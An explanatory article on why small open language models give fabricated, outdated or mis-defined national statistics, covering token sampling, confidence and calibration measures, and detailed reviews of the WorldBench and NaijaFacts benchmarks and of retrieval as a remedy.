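# Fabricated National Statistics from Small Open Language Models, and How to Measure Them

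## What the failure is, and the terms needed to follow the evidence

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Some are small enough to run on a laptop or a phone, and their developers publish them for anyone to download. When people ask these models for national statistics, the replies often contain exact figures that match no official source. This is one form of hallucination, a term that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses for overconfident, plausible falsehoods.

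Suppose someone asks a small model whether people work longer weeks in Germany or the Netherlands, and it replies, "Germany, 40.5 hours against 36." (This reply is invented, not real model output.) *Average work week nearly 36 hours in the EU in 2025*, published by the EU's statistical office, Eurostat, gives averages of 33.9 hours for Germany and 31.9 for the Netherlands, including part-time workers. The reply names the right country, but its figures are 6.6 hours too high for Germany and 4.1 too high for the Netherlands, and its wording gives no sign of these errors. An average of 40.5 hours would put Germany above Greece, which had the longest average week in the EU at 39.6 hours.

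### How a model writes a number

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Gemma 4, a family of open models from Google DeepMind, has a vocabulary of about 262,000 of them. At every step the model computes a score z for each token in the vocabulary, taking into account the text so far, and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

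p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which the user or the software sets. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next one. For Gemma 4, Google DeepMind recommends a temperature of 1 and a random draw from at most the 64 most probable tokens.

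A model could produce the German figure in the invented reply as follows. After the words "the average working week in Germany lasts", digits have nearly all the probability. Suppose "3" has a probability of 0.55 and "4" has 0.42, and the model samples "4". It can then no longer produce the correct 33.9. Next it samples "0" with a probability of 0.6, the decimal point with 0.9 and "5" with 0.3. (These probabilities are also invented, and some models write several digits as one token.) The product of the four is about 0.07, so 40.5 had roughly a 7% chance of appearing, but the reader sees only the figure and not its probability.

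The model does not look anything up during this procedure. If it learned the German average well in training, it assigns high probabilities to the right digits and usually produces the right number. If it did not, it spreads the probability over digits that would look natural in such a sentence, and the draw still produces a digit. Always taking the most probable token would make the reply repeatable, but the most probable digit may still be wrong.

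Asking a model the same question several times can expose a guess. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with some 600 billion parameters, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the correct date is in autumn. *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* (2026) documents the same instability in much smaller models, mostly from before 2025. Even on prompts that a model could sometimes answer correctly, between 66.4% and 87.6% of the sampled answers were wrong, depending on the model. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) measured this instability in 23 models, including the newer Qwen3.5. They asked each model every multiple-choice question ten times and used the share of the most frequent answer as the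 model's confidence.

### Parameters, tuning and closed-book questions

Whatever a model has retained about working hours is stored in its parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Their count is the usual measure of a model's size, but there is no agreed cutoff for "small." *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing* (2026) found that some published definitions set an upper bound of roughly 5 to 10 billion parameters, while others require that the model run at a practical speed on consumer hardware. Here, a small open model is one with up to about 10 billion parameters that anyone can download and run locally. The count also depends on which parameters are included. The smallest Gemma 4 model, E2B, has 2.3 billion "effective" parameters but 5.1 billion in total, because the total includes large tables that the model uses only to look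 up each token quickly.

Pretraining on general text produces a base model, which only continues the text it receives and may follow a question with more questions. Instruction tuning trains the model further on example requests and answers so that it replies. Google DeepMind publishes both base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 4. Domain adaptation is further training on text or examples from one field, language or region, usually to specialize a general model. It can make a model hallucinate more. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026), a finance-tuned model had a hallucination rate of 82.5% on one of three test levels, compared with 5.4% for its base model.

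A closed-book question is one the model must answer from its parameters, without search or supplied documents. Statistical questions are hard to answer this way, even for very large models. *NaijaFacts* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, a commercial model from Anthropic, correctly answered 97.7% of political questions about African countries but 26.0% of statistical ones.

### Four errors that look alike

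A reply to the working-hours question can be wrong in four ways, and a reader cannot tell which from the reply alone.

A fabricated statistic is a specific figure, stated as fact, that matches no official value for the quantity it describes. The 36 hours for the Netherlands are an example. Eurostat's *Actual and usual hours of work* (2025) gives several Dutch averages for 2024, including 38.6 hours for men in full-time jobs and 35.1 for women in full-time jobs, but none is 36. The article does give 36.0 hours as the average for the whole European Union, but that figure is false for the Netherlands.

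An outdated figure was once correct. The Dutch average was 32.1 hours in 2024 and 31.9 in 2025, so a model that answers 32.1 for 2025 is giving the previous year's figure. Germany's average was 33.9 in both years, so a model giving the 2024 figure would appear up to date. Some outdated answers are unavoidable without search. Gemma 4's training data end in January 2025, and Eurostat extracted the data for its 2024 article in May 2025, so the newest full-year averages of this kind that the training data could include were probably those for 2023.

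Some figures are correct, but for a different definition. The German figure in the invented reply is an example. Destatis' *9% of all people in full-time employment worked more than 48 hours* (2022), a press release from Germany's Federal Statistical Office, gives exactly 40.5 hours as the average week of people in full-time employment. Eurostat's 33.9 is lower largely because it also counts part-time workers. The figure in the reply is therefore wrong for the question but right for full-time workers. A model that wrote it might have retained the full-time average or landed on it by chance, and we can't tell which from the reply alone. Labels such as "fabricated" and "outdated" describe how a figure relates to the official tables, not what happened inside the model. To apply them, a tester needs to fix a reference value in advance, meaning the official figure used to score the answer, with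 its source, definition and year.

Choosing the wrong country in a comparison is a different error, because it can occur with or without wrong figures. "The Netherlands" would be the wrong choice whatever figures came with it. The invented reply still chooses correctly because both its figures are too high, and the German one by more. A coin toss would also pick Germany half the time, while a random guess at a number with one decimal place would almost never be correct, so good results on comparisons are weak evidence that a model holds the figures.

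### Counting the answers

A model can also decline to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". Researchers call this an abstention, and how a test treats abstentions changes its results a good deal. The error rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of questions. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model either answered wrongly or abstained from. Some papers use "hallucination rate" for other quantities, such as the share of outputs that are wrong.

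Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, gets 20 right and 50 wrong, and abstains on 30. Its error rate is 50%. Its hallucination rate is 62.5%, because it gave wrong answers to 50 of the 80 questions it didn't get right. If it instead guesses on the 30 questions and gets three right, its accuracy rises from 20% to 23%, but its error rate rises to 77% and its hallucination rate to 100%.

Comparison questions need their own measures. Pairwise accuracy is the share of two-way comparisons in which the model picks the right item; guessing would score about 50%. Internal consistency is the share of comparisons in which the model's choice agrees with the figures it gives when asked about each item separately. For example, a model might correctly pick Germany over the Netherlands as the country with more hours, but give 34 hours for Germany and 36 for the Netherlands in separate questions. Its choice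 would be accurate but inconsistent with its own figures. A model can also give consistent answers that are all wrong.

### Two meanings of "confident"

The invented reply gives the German figure assertively, without "about" or "perhaps", but that figure had a probability of 7% in the calculation above. People use the word "confidence" for both the assertiveness of the wording and the probability. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) separates verbalised confidence, which a model expresses in words or numbers, from token confidence, which researchers compute from the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

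On individual questions, a model's stated confidence is only weakly correlated with the probability it assigns to its answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, had 30 open models rate their own answers from 0 to 10 and compared each rating with the probability of the chosen answer. The average correlation was 0.135, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect positive one. Ratings from small models may carry almost no information. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The same paper argues that these models contain a useful internal signal that doesn't reach the text.

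Calibration is agreement between confidence and how often the answers are right. A common measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts the answers into B groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|, summed over b = 1 to B

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total number of answers. If a model gives every answer 90% confidence and gets 60% of them right, its ECE is 0.30.

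Token probability was the best confidence measure that Terranova and colleagues tested on multiple-choice questions, but it was poorly calibrated on free-form answers. When they removed the answer options and averaged the probabilities of the tokens in each reply, instruction-tuned models of 8 to 12 billion parameters had an ECE of 0.537. The models' verbal hedges did slightly better, at 0.490, which is still very poor. Terranova and colleagues' explanation is that the averaged probability reflects how fluent the text is. A question about weekly hours calls for a free-form answer, so even a high probability for "40.5" would be weak evidence that the figure is correct.

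Studies disagree about how instruction tuning affects the calibration of verbalised confidence. Zhang and colleagues found worse calibration in instruction-tuned models, whose stated ratings had an average ECE of 0.287, compared with 0.191 for base models. Terranova and colleagues found that tuning consistently improved calibration, which they attribute to the tuned models' better grasp of instructions and answer formats. Part of the conflict may come from the prompts, since Zhang and colleagues showed their base models two worked examples of the format. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* offers some support for this explanation, showing that even with identical answers, the ranking of verbalised and token confidence can change with the method of comparison.

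### Why people use small models, and why they miss the error

There are strong practical reasons to use small models. *HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that a leading commercial model costs $50 per million tokens of output, while a local model has no price per token and sends no data to a third party. Privacy can matter more than price. EU law restricts the transfer of health data outside the Union, and lawyers need a client's informed consent before they enter confidences into a self-learning AI tool. A contract with a cloud provider can cover such data, but it takes legal review, technical staff and a budget, which many organisations lack. Local models also work without a connection. On its *Gemma 4* page, Google DeepMind advertises the two smallest versions as running completely offline on phones and on the Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer.

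They have also become much better. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) estimates that the share of queries that local models can handle rose from 23.2% to 71.3% between 2023 and 2025, counting models that use fewer than 20 billion parameters at a time. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style test, the Gemma 4 model with 4.5 billion effective parameters scores 69.4%, while a 27-billion-parameter model from the previous generation scores 67.6%. Such scores give users some reason to trust a model on their phone with a question about the Dutch working week, but they don't measure whether the model can produce that figure correctly. Working offline also rules out a web search, the easiest remedy, so the figure can be looked up only if someone has stored the official tables on the device. Google DeepMind warns that the models "are not knowledge bases" and may produce incorrect or outdated statements, but the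 warning is in the documentation, so a person reading "40.5 hours" will not see it.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can spot wrong answers from older commercial models unaided. Participants read an answer with its explanation and estimated the chance that it was correct. They gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one about 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' own internal probabilities ranked the correct answer higher 75% to 78% of the time. Longer explanations raised participants' trust but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

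The decimal place may add to the effect, though the evidence is mixed. *Numerical Feedback Roundness Affects the Choice of the Self vs. Others* cites several studies in which people judged precise numbers to be more credible and accurate than round ones. But *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable* found that people believed medical risks more readily when they were given as whole numbers than as decimals. Neither paper deals with national statistics.

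Hedged wording helps when it tracks the model's probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues simulated a system that showed "I am not sure" explanations only where the model's internal confidence was low, and participants' estimates came closer to the truth. Newer work by Terranova and colleagues suggests a limit. They asked native speakers of seven languages how much confidence various hedges convey, and English speakers gave ranges that averaged about 23 percentage points wide. Japanese speakers interpreted expressions of high certainty as weaker than speakers of the other languages did. The ranges people assigned to hedges also did not match the models' confidence in the answers containing those hedges.

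## WorldBench: World Bank figures for about 200 countries, asked of 20 models

Measuring how large the errors usually are, and which countries they affect most, requires asking many models the same questions about many countries and checking the replies against official tables. *WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) was the first large test of this kind and covered 20 models released in 2023. Those models are now obsolete, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. The study's details still matter because newer work supports several of its findings and because its scoring has gaps that a better test needs to close.

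### The questions and the parser

The World Bank publishes yearly statistics, called indicators, for nearly every country. Moayeri and colleagues chose 11: population, GDP, GDP per employed person, unemployment, CO2 emissions per person, the renewable share of energy use, agricultural land, access to electricity, public spending on education, maternal mortality and women's share of seats in parliament. They did not include working hours. Each indicator has official values for 202 countries on average, so each model was asked 2,225 questions.

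Fifteen of the models were open and had between 2.7 and 14 billion parameters. Nine of these had fewer than 10 billion and so count as small, including Microsoft's Phi-2 and the smaller versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's Qwen. The other five were commercial: two from OpenAI, one from Google, and Cohere's Command, counted twice because it was tested with and without web search.

Each question came after one worked example, which used Switzerland, and an instruction to give only the number. A short program called a parser then searched each reply for the figure. It removed special characters, took the first number in most cases, and converted words such as "million". It found a number in 88.9% of the 44,500 replies. The researchers checked 945 of these by hand and found that the parser had read 98.7% correctly. It had read 93.7% correctly among 825 replies with very large errors, so a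 few of those errors were parsing mistakes.

The study used the average of the official figures available for 2020 to 2022 as the reference value. This kept countries with missing years in the test, but a correctly recalled figure for 2022 could count as slightly wrong. Official figures for single years between 2018 and 2022 differed from these averages by 5.6% on average, and by 10.3% for women in parliament, so no model could have reached an error of zero.

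### Absolute relative error

Moayeri and colleagues scored each figure with the absolute relative error:

error = |a − b| / max(a, b)

Here a is the model's figure and b is the reference value. An exact match gives 0, and the error can't exceed 1. For the invented reply about Germany, which gave 40.5 hours where Eurostat has 33.9, the error is 6.6 / 40.5 = 0.163.

For the second example, suppose a country has 18 million inhabitants and a model answers 1.8 million. The error is 16.2 / 18 = 0.9. If the model answers 180 million, the error is 162 / 180, which is also 0.9. The usual method, dividing by the reference value, would give 0.9 for the first answer and 9 for the second, so a few answers like the second could dominate an average. One reply in the study was wrong by almost exactly a factor of ten, and the researchers point out that two numbers can differ by very few tokens and still be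 far apart in value.

An error of e means the larger figure is 1 / (1 − e) times the smaller one. At 0.4 the two differ by a factor of about 1.7, and at 0.9 by a factor of 10.

The score also depends on how much the quantity varies between countries. An answer of 40.5 hours for Germany's average working week is bad, yet its error of 0.163 is lower than the average error of any model in the study. Countries' working weeks lie within a few hours of each other, while their populations range from thousands to more than a billion. Where values cluster, a model can score well by giving the same answer for every country. For example, "100%" is right or nearly right for electricity access in many countries.

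### How large the errors were

The best model had a mean error of 0.19, and most models were near 0.4. The error varied considerably by indicator. The lowest mean error by any model was 0.036 for population and 0.058 for electricity access, but averaged over all models, the error exceeded 0.3 on nine of the 11 indicators.

A mean error of 0.4 can arise when every figure is off by a factor of 1.7, or when 60% are exact and the rest are worthless. Medians, which Moayeri and colleagues also report, help distinguish these cases. Without GPT-4, the median error for North America was 0.19 and the mean was 0.325, so most answers there were fairly close and some were far off. For Sub-Saharan Africa, the median was 0.462 and the mean was 0.475, so large errors were typical.

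Over all 20 models, the mean error was 0.316 for North America and 0.461 for Sub-Saharan Africa. The World Bank's North America includes only the United States, Canada and Bermuda, which are few countries to base a comparison on, but the much larger Europe and Central Asia group had almost the same error, 0.321. The mean error was also lower for high-income countries (0.346) than for low-income ones (0.480). The low-income group had the highest error in 18 of the 20 models.

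The cause of this gap is less clear. A country's error correlated only weakly with its population (−0.14) and its GDP (−0.19). *WorldBench* suggests that the models were trained on less text about some countries, although the World Bank's own tables include poor countries too and were probably in the training data. *NanoKnow* (2026) makes this explanation more plausible. It used very small models trained on a public corpus, so it was possible to count the documents that contained each answer. Accuracy on general questions was more than twice as high for frequent answers as for rare ones. A figure that appears in one table and almost nowhere else may not be repeated enough for a model to learn it. The gap persists in models newer than those of 2023, as *NaijaFacts* found for Nigerian statistics.

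In a side experiment, the researchers reran the 15 open models with Mali instead of Switzerland as the worked example, to check whether the order of the income groups would change. The order stayed the same, but the gap in mean error between the richest and poorest groups shrank from 0.155 to 0.067. The error rose from 0.382 to 0.412 for high-income countries and fell from 0.537 to 0.479 for low-income countries. This may be a sign of guessing. A model that has retained a country's figure should give the same answer with either example, but if it is guessing, the number in the example may pull its answer closer, and Mali's numbers are closer to those of other poor countries. The study did not test this explanation.

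Larger models did better than smaller versions of the same model, and chat-tuned models (those instruction-tuned for conversation) did better than their base versions. In the same side experiment, with Switzerland as the example, the open models had a mean error of 0.346 for North America and 0.515 for Sub-Saharan Africa. If every model counts equally in the overall averages, the five commercial models must have averaged about 0.23 and 0.30.

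Chat-tuned models may have done better only because they were better at putting the requested number first, where the parser looked for it, and not because they had retained more facts. The advantage of size also has limits. *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) tested 13 newer models on US counties, using census figures such as median household income. No model got more than 15.5% of the numerical questions right, and across the whole benchmark larger models had no consistent advantage over smaller ones. One possible reason is that many county figures are too obscure for even a large model to retain.

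### The replies that the test left out

The parser found no number in 11.1% of the replies. Moayeri and colleagues inspected 450 of these and found that 85.2% contained no usable answer because they were empty, garbled or refusals. The study dropped every reply without a parsed number before computing the errors, so the results describe only the replies the parser could read.

Suppose three models each receive 100 questions. The first answers all of them, 40 with an error of 0.1 and 60 with 0.6, so its mean error is 0.40. The second gives the same 40 good answers and replies "I don't know" to the other 60 questions. The third gives the same 40 good answers and 60 lines of gibberish. The second and third both score 0.10, although only the second handled the other 60 questions sensibly.

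The scores therefore measure how far off a model's answers were when it gave a number, not how willing it was to guess. They can't be used to calculate a hallucination rate, which requires counting abstentions. Comparisons between models are also less reliable, because a model that gives no number on the hardest questions will look better than one that tries. The instruction to give only the number probably made abstentions rarer than in ordinary use.

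### Figures that name the World Bank as their source

Some models added text anyway, and 650 replies, about 1.5% of the total, mentioned the World Bank. These replies had a mean error of 0.465 and were no more accurate than the others.

The study's code, a copy of which is on Ecosyste.ms, searches each reply for the words "World Bank" and for a year close to 2020. It then compares the model's figure with the official value for that year and with the values for every year from 2015 to 2022. The second comparison can identify a real figure given with the wrong year. In one reply, the figure had an error of 0.383 for the year cited but was within 4% of the following year's value. Since 0.465 is an average, some of the other replies may also have been correct, but a reader could not have identified them by their mention of the World Bank. The phrase often appears with such statistics in ordinary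 text, so a model can learn to write it without learning the World Bank's figures.

Small models released since then still often invent sources. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked the results with an automated service. Only 22 of the 215 references produced by Llama 3.2 1B, a 2024 model with one billion parameters, were verifiable. The service fully verified 30% of references from Llama models with 8 billion parameters and could not verify 42%. For Llama models with 405 billion parameters, the figures were 72% and 13%.

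Qwen3 8B, from 2025, did worse than its size would suggest. It scored 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines whether a reference is real and whether it is relevant. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.847. Qwen's 236 references had only 62 different first-author surnames, and the surname "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. Smith and colleagues describe such names as fillers for a slot in a template, much as "40.5" can fill the slot for a number of hours. They required the models to give references, whereas the 2023 models mentioned the World Bank unprompted, so the two rates are not comparable. They also caution that their results may not apply to numerical facts.

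### Outdated figures

Some errors could have come from outdated figures. To check, Moayeri and colleagues compared the replies with official values from different years. They ran the study in December 2023, when the newest values were for 2022, and 13 of the 20 models had their lowest error against the 2021 values. In the most extreme case, the error rose from 0.50 against 2021 to 0.54 against 2022.

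This is suggestive, but the years may not be comparable. Five of the 11 indicators had no values for 2022, including electricity access, on which models could do very well. Two of the five, CO2 emissions and maternal mortality, had none for 2021 either. If the yearly averages leave out missing values, part of the rise after 2021 could come from losing easier questions.

Age can explain only a small part of the errors, because official values typically changed by a few percent over these years, while most models had a mean error near 0.4. Specifying a year didn't help much. The mean error for low-income countries was 0.466 when the researchers asked for the 2021 value and 0.497 when they named no year, and the missing indicators may account for some of that difference.

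### Variation across repeated answers

Moayeri and colleagues also tested how well repeating a question reveals that a model is guessing. They asked each question five times and divided the standard deviation of the answers by their mean, so that the spread could be compared between large and small quantities. They then calculated how strongly this spread correlated with error across countries.

The correlation between the spread of answers and their error was 0.749 for population and 0.653 for electricity access, so disagreement between answers was a useful warning for these two indicators. For most of the others it was between 0.3 and 0.4, which means the spread accounted for roughly a tenth of the variation in error. For GDP per employed person it was −0.016, or almost no relation.

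Working hours could easily be one of the weak cases. Suppose a model gives Germany's average week as 40.5, 40, 40.5, 41 and 40 hours. The relative spread is only about 0.01, but every answer is at least six hours too high. Repeating the question would miss this error because it only detects guesses that vary.

### Retrieval as a remedy

The largest improvement in the study came from retrieval, which means finding documents and giving them to the model with the question. Web search cut the mean error of Cohere's model from 0.416 to 0.231. It also reduced the gap between income groups from 0.15 to 0.02, about what a random grouping of countries would produce. Still, an error of 0.231 corresponds to a factor of 1.3, which is more than copying numbers from a table should produce.

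Cohere's model was commercial. For small models, the closest newer evidence comes from *Exploring the Meta-level Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Ferguson, Bundy and Nuamah, 2026), in which models had access to stored World Bank tables. A typical question is which country in Western Europe had the highest secondary school enrolment in 2017. The model has to search for the right indicator, get its code and the countries' codes, retrieve each value, and pick the largest. For each step, it chooses a program to run and the input to give it.

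Qwen3 4B answered 60% of 400 such questions correctly, well above the 39% of Llama 3.3 70B, a model more than 17 times its size, but below the 84% of Qwen3 32B. Two Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters scored close to zero. Ferguson and colleagues saw no invented data values, because the models always tried to retrieve them. Some models did invent codes for indicators and countries, which led to failed lookups and wrong answers. Qwen3 4B made at least one faulty call on 67% of the questions but often recovered after reading the error message. All 400 questions had complete data, so the results don't show whether a small model would fill in a figure that the table lacks.

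Training a small model to search can help a lot. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions on many subjects. In the *Jan-nano Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-4B with web search answered 59.2% of them correctly, and a version trained to use search tools answered 80.7%. *Lucy* (2025) reports 78.3% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Few of these questions resemble a request for average weekly hours, where several official figures may fit the wording.

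Search can also make answers worse. In the county test by Gao and colleagues, it raised accuracy by 13.6% for Google's Gemini but lowered it by 11.4% for OpenAI's GPT models. Many of the answers were in local news, forum threads and scattered public records that search engines cover poorly. Documents don't fully make up for what a model failed to learn. The models in *NanoKnow* did better on answers that had been frequent in their training data, even when they received supporting text.

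In *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics*, Lageweg, Goes and colleagues (2026) had four models write database queries for more than 2,000 tables from Statistics Netherlands, the country's statistical office. The smallest model had 27 billion parameters. Even with the right tables supplied, no model got more than 16% of its answers fully correct. This score understates how often the models found the right values. In another 17% to 53% of cases, depending on the run, the query returned exactly the right values and usually differed from the correct answer only in its columns.

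Finding the right table was a separate problem. The better of two search methods placed every table a question needed in its top five results for 65% of the English questions and 56% of the Dutch ones. Many tables look nearly identical but can define the same term differently. For example, "green energy" includes biomass in one table and excludes it in another. A model that retrieves the wrong table will give a real official figure for a different definition, like the 40.5 hours that is correct for Germans in full-time jobs.

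The World Bank's data blog warns that even when a model retrieves the correct value, it may round it, merge it with others or restate it in a way that changes its meaning. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) gives the example of a model that reports the Philippines' 2024 GDP growth as 6% when the official figure is 5.7%. The paper proposes checking each number in a reply against the official data, so that readers can see whether that figure is correct instead of relying on the model's average accuracy.

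## NaijaFacts: official statistics asked of large models and of two small adapted ones

WorldBench used only English questions. In *NaijaFacts*, from November 2026, researchers at Amazon Web Services and Nigeria's Obafemi Awolowo University asked eight newer models for official statistics in five languages. Two of the eight, N-ATLaS and AfroLlama-V1, are small open models that their developers made by training Meta's Llama 3 8B further on African languages. On English questions about Nigeria, N-ATLaS got 15% right, AfroLlama-V1 got 11%, and the best large model got 29%.

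### One question in fifteen versions

Native speakers of Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin (an English-derived creole) wrote 100 questions, mostly about population and health statistics, and translated them into English. Each question also has a version about the United Kingdom and one about the United States. With five languages and three countries, each question has 15 versions, so every model answered 1,500 questions.

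The 100 reference values for Nigeria come from official publications, 81 of them from the 2024 Nigeria Demographic and Health Survey. For the other two countries, an AI research assistant searched official sources for each figure, and the people who wrote the questions checked and corrected its answers.

A model that gives a wrong fertility rate for Nigeria when asked in Yorùbá may have misread the question, or it may never have learned the figure. Asking again in English helps distinguish the two. A correct English answer means the model had learned the figure but failed because the question was in Yorùbá. If the English answer is also wrong, the language can't be the only cause. The versions of the question about Britain and the United States then show whether the model fails on this type of question in general or mainly for Nigeria.

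The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the eight models.

| Country in the question | English | Pidgin | Hausa | Igbo | Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 20.1 | 17.5 | 15.1 | 13.2 | 11.2 |
| United Kingdom | 49.2 | 44.9 | 35.2 | 34.2 | 27.5 |
| United States | 50.2 | 44.2 | 35.1 | 33.5 | 26.6 |

In English, the models did about 30 points worse on Nigeria than on the other two countries. Switching from English to Yorùbá lowered accuracy on Nigeria by only 9 points, and *NaijaFacts* concludes that missing knowledge is by far the larger problem. Measuring in points exaggerates the contrast, though, because a model with 20% accuracy can lose at most 20 points. In relative terms, the models lost 44% of their correct answers about Nigeria when the language switched to Yorùbá, 44% of those about the UK and 47% of those about the US. They gave 59% fewer correct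 answers about Nigeria than about the UK, in both English and Yorùbá. Missing knowledge is still the larger problem, but by a smaller margin, and the two problems seem to act independently.

The researchers also kept the questions in the Nigerian languages but told the models to answer in English. Average accuracy changed by less than two points in every language, so the models' difficulty was not writing answers in those languages. They could still have misunderstood the questions. The paper goes too far when it concludes that a model that fails on a Nigerian fact in Yorùbá does not know the fact, since the models got nearly twice as many of the same questions right when asked in English.

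Models answer some factual questions better in the local language. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2025) asked models in 13 languages which country a city, artist or landmark belongs to. Llama 3 8B was wrong on 4.6% of questions asked in the country's language and 25.8% of those asked in other languages. Guessing may account for part of this difference, because a model that answers "Nepal" to every question in Nepali gets all the questions about Nepal right. A model can't guess a fertility rate this way. The Nigerian survey report is also in English, so a model has less chance to learn its figures from Yorùbá text.

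### Scores by model

These are the percentages of correct answers about Nigeria.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | English | Pidgin | Hausa | Igbo | Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | not given | 29 | 23 | 25 | 25 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 | not given | 28 | 26 | 29 | 31 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | not given | 28 | 26 | 21 | 25 | 24 |
| Qwen3 | 235 | 18 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 | 17 | 14 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
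| Kimi K2.5 | not given | 15 | 17 | 13 | 9 | 5 |
| N-ATLaS | 8 | 15 | 11 | 12 | 6 | 8 |
| AfroLlama-V1 | 8 | 11 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 5 |

With 100 questions, a score of 15% has a margin of error of about plus or minus seven points. The test therefore can't rank N-ATLaS against Kimi K2.5, Mistral Large 3 or Qwen3 in English, though the gap between N-ATLaS and the top three is probably real.

On the British and American questions, the top three models scored between 66% and 79% in English. The paper shows the small models' scores for these countries only as bars in a chart. The averages over all eight models imply that the other five averaged somewhere between 31% and 41%. The small models probably also answer British and American questions more accurately than Nigerian ones, but the exact difference is unclear.

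Even the low Nigerian scores overstate the models' knowledge of national statistics. Eleven of the questions are about the statistical system itself, such as what the abbreviation NPC stands for (the National Population Commission). Across all models and languages, 59.8% of the answers to these were correct, compared with 8.6% for the 81 questions from the 2024 survey. The eleven questions accounted for more than 40% of all correct answers about Nigeria. Some of the survey questions are also easy to guess. In English, all eight models correctly gave the age range of the women interviewed as 15 to 49, but this is the usual range in this international series of surveys, so a model can give it without having learned any Nigerian result. AfroLlama-V1's 11 correct answers may therefore include very few actual statistics.

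### Whether size helps

The paper's abstract states that "scale does not help". Some scores support this. Mistral Large 3 has 84 times as many parameters as N-ATLaS but got only two more English questions right. However, the top three models got nearly twice as many right as N-ATLaS, and their developers don't disclose their sizes, so outsiders can't tell how much of that lead comes from scale. The paper itself calls the small models' weak results unsurprising given their size, and suggests closing the gap may take "frontier scale" or training on African data.

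Stronger models score higher on Nigerian statistics, but they still do far worse on them than on UK and US statistics. For the top three models, the gap is at least 37 points in English.

### What the small models could have learned

Most of the Nigerian answers had not been published when the small models came out. The 81 questions come from the DHS Program's *Nigeria Demographic and Health Survey 2024* (2025), which appeared in October 2025. The interviews ran from December 2023 to May 2024, according to the health data catalogue entry GHDx's *Nigeria Demographic and Health Survey 2023-2024*. A preliminary report, the DHS Program's *Nigeria Demographic and Health Survey 2023-24* (2024), followed in October 2024.

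AfroLlama-V1, a multilingual Llama 3 model from the health organisation Jacaranda, dates from July 2024, before even the preliminary report (Jacaranda, 2024). *N-ATLaS-LLM*, Awarri Technologies' documentation for the other small model, is from September 2025, and its sample output gives a knowledge cutoff of December 2023. N-ATLaS could have learned some preliminary figures from its additional training, but nothing from the final report. Qwen3 has a similar problem, because the name of the tested version dates it to July 2025.

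On most of the survey questions, then, the small models could only guess, extrapolate or give an older figure. Their scores of 15% and 11% are poor estimates of how many official statistics such models retain, but they show what happens when a user asks for a figure newer than the model, which is common.

Some of the wrong answers may also have been real statistics. Vanguard's *Nigeria's total fertility rate drops to 4.8 per woman in five years* (2025), a newspaper report on the survey, gives the previous rate, from 2018, as 5.3. A model that answers 5.3 for 2024 is giving an outdated figure, not a fabricated one, but *NaijaFacts* counts both as wrong.

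The paper argues that the age of the models' knowledge does not explain the low scores, because accuracy was no higher on questions about the 2006 census than on those about 2024. This argument depends on only three questions, with 11 correct answers out of 120 (9.2%), and one obscure question can change such a figure substantially. For large models, better evidence comes from the paper's extension to all 54 African countries, where the answers don't depend on one recent survey. Claude Opus 5, the only model in that test, got 26.0% of the statistical questions right, close to its 28% on Nigeria.

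### What the test can't say about adaptation

*NaijaFacts* also concludes that adapting a model to Nigerian languages does not give it Nigerian knowledge. But the researchers didn't test Llama 3 8B, the model N-ATLaS was adapted from. It might have scored 5% or 20%, so their results don't show whether the adaptation added any knowledge.

The conclusion is plausible for N-ATLaS because Awarri Technologies does not list official statistical tables among its training data. The listed data, about 392 million tokens in all, are existing instruction data, machine translations of it and new examples generated from Nigerian news sites. *How much did N-ATLaS-LLM move the needle?* (2025) made the missing comparison on other tasks. N-ATLaS scored 49.6 out of 100 for translating English into Hausa, against 26.0 for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. On English exam questions, the result depended on the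 prompt. N-ATLaS scored 49.6% against 50.4% for the base model when neither used a chat format, and 52.0% against 41.0% for the instruction-tuned model when both did.

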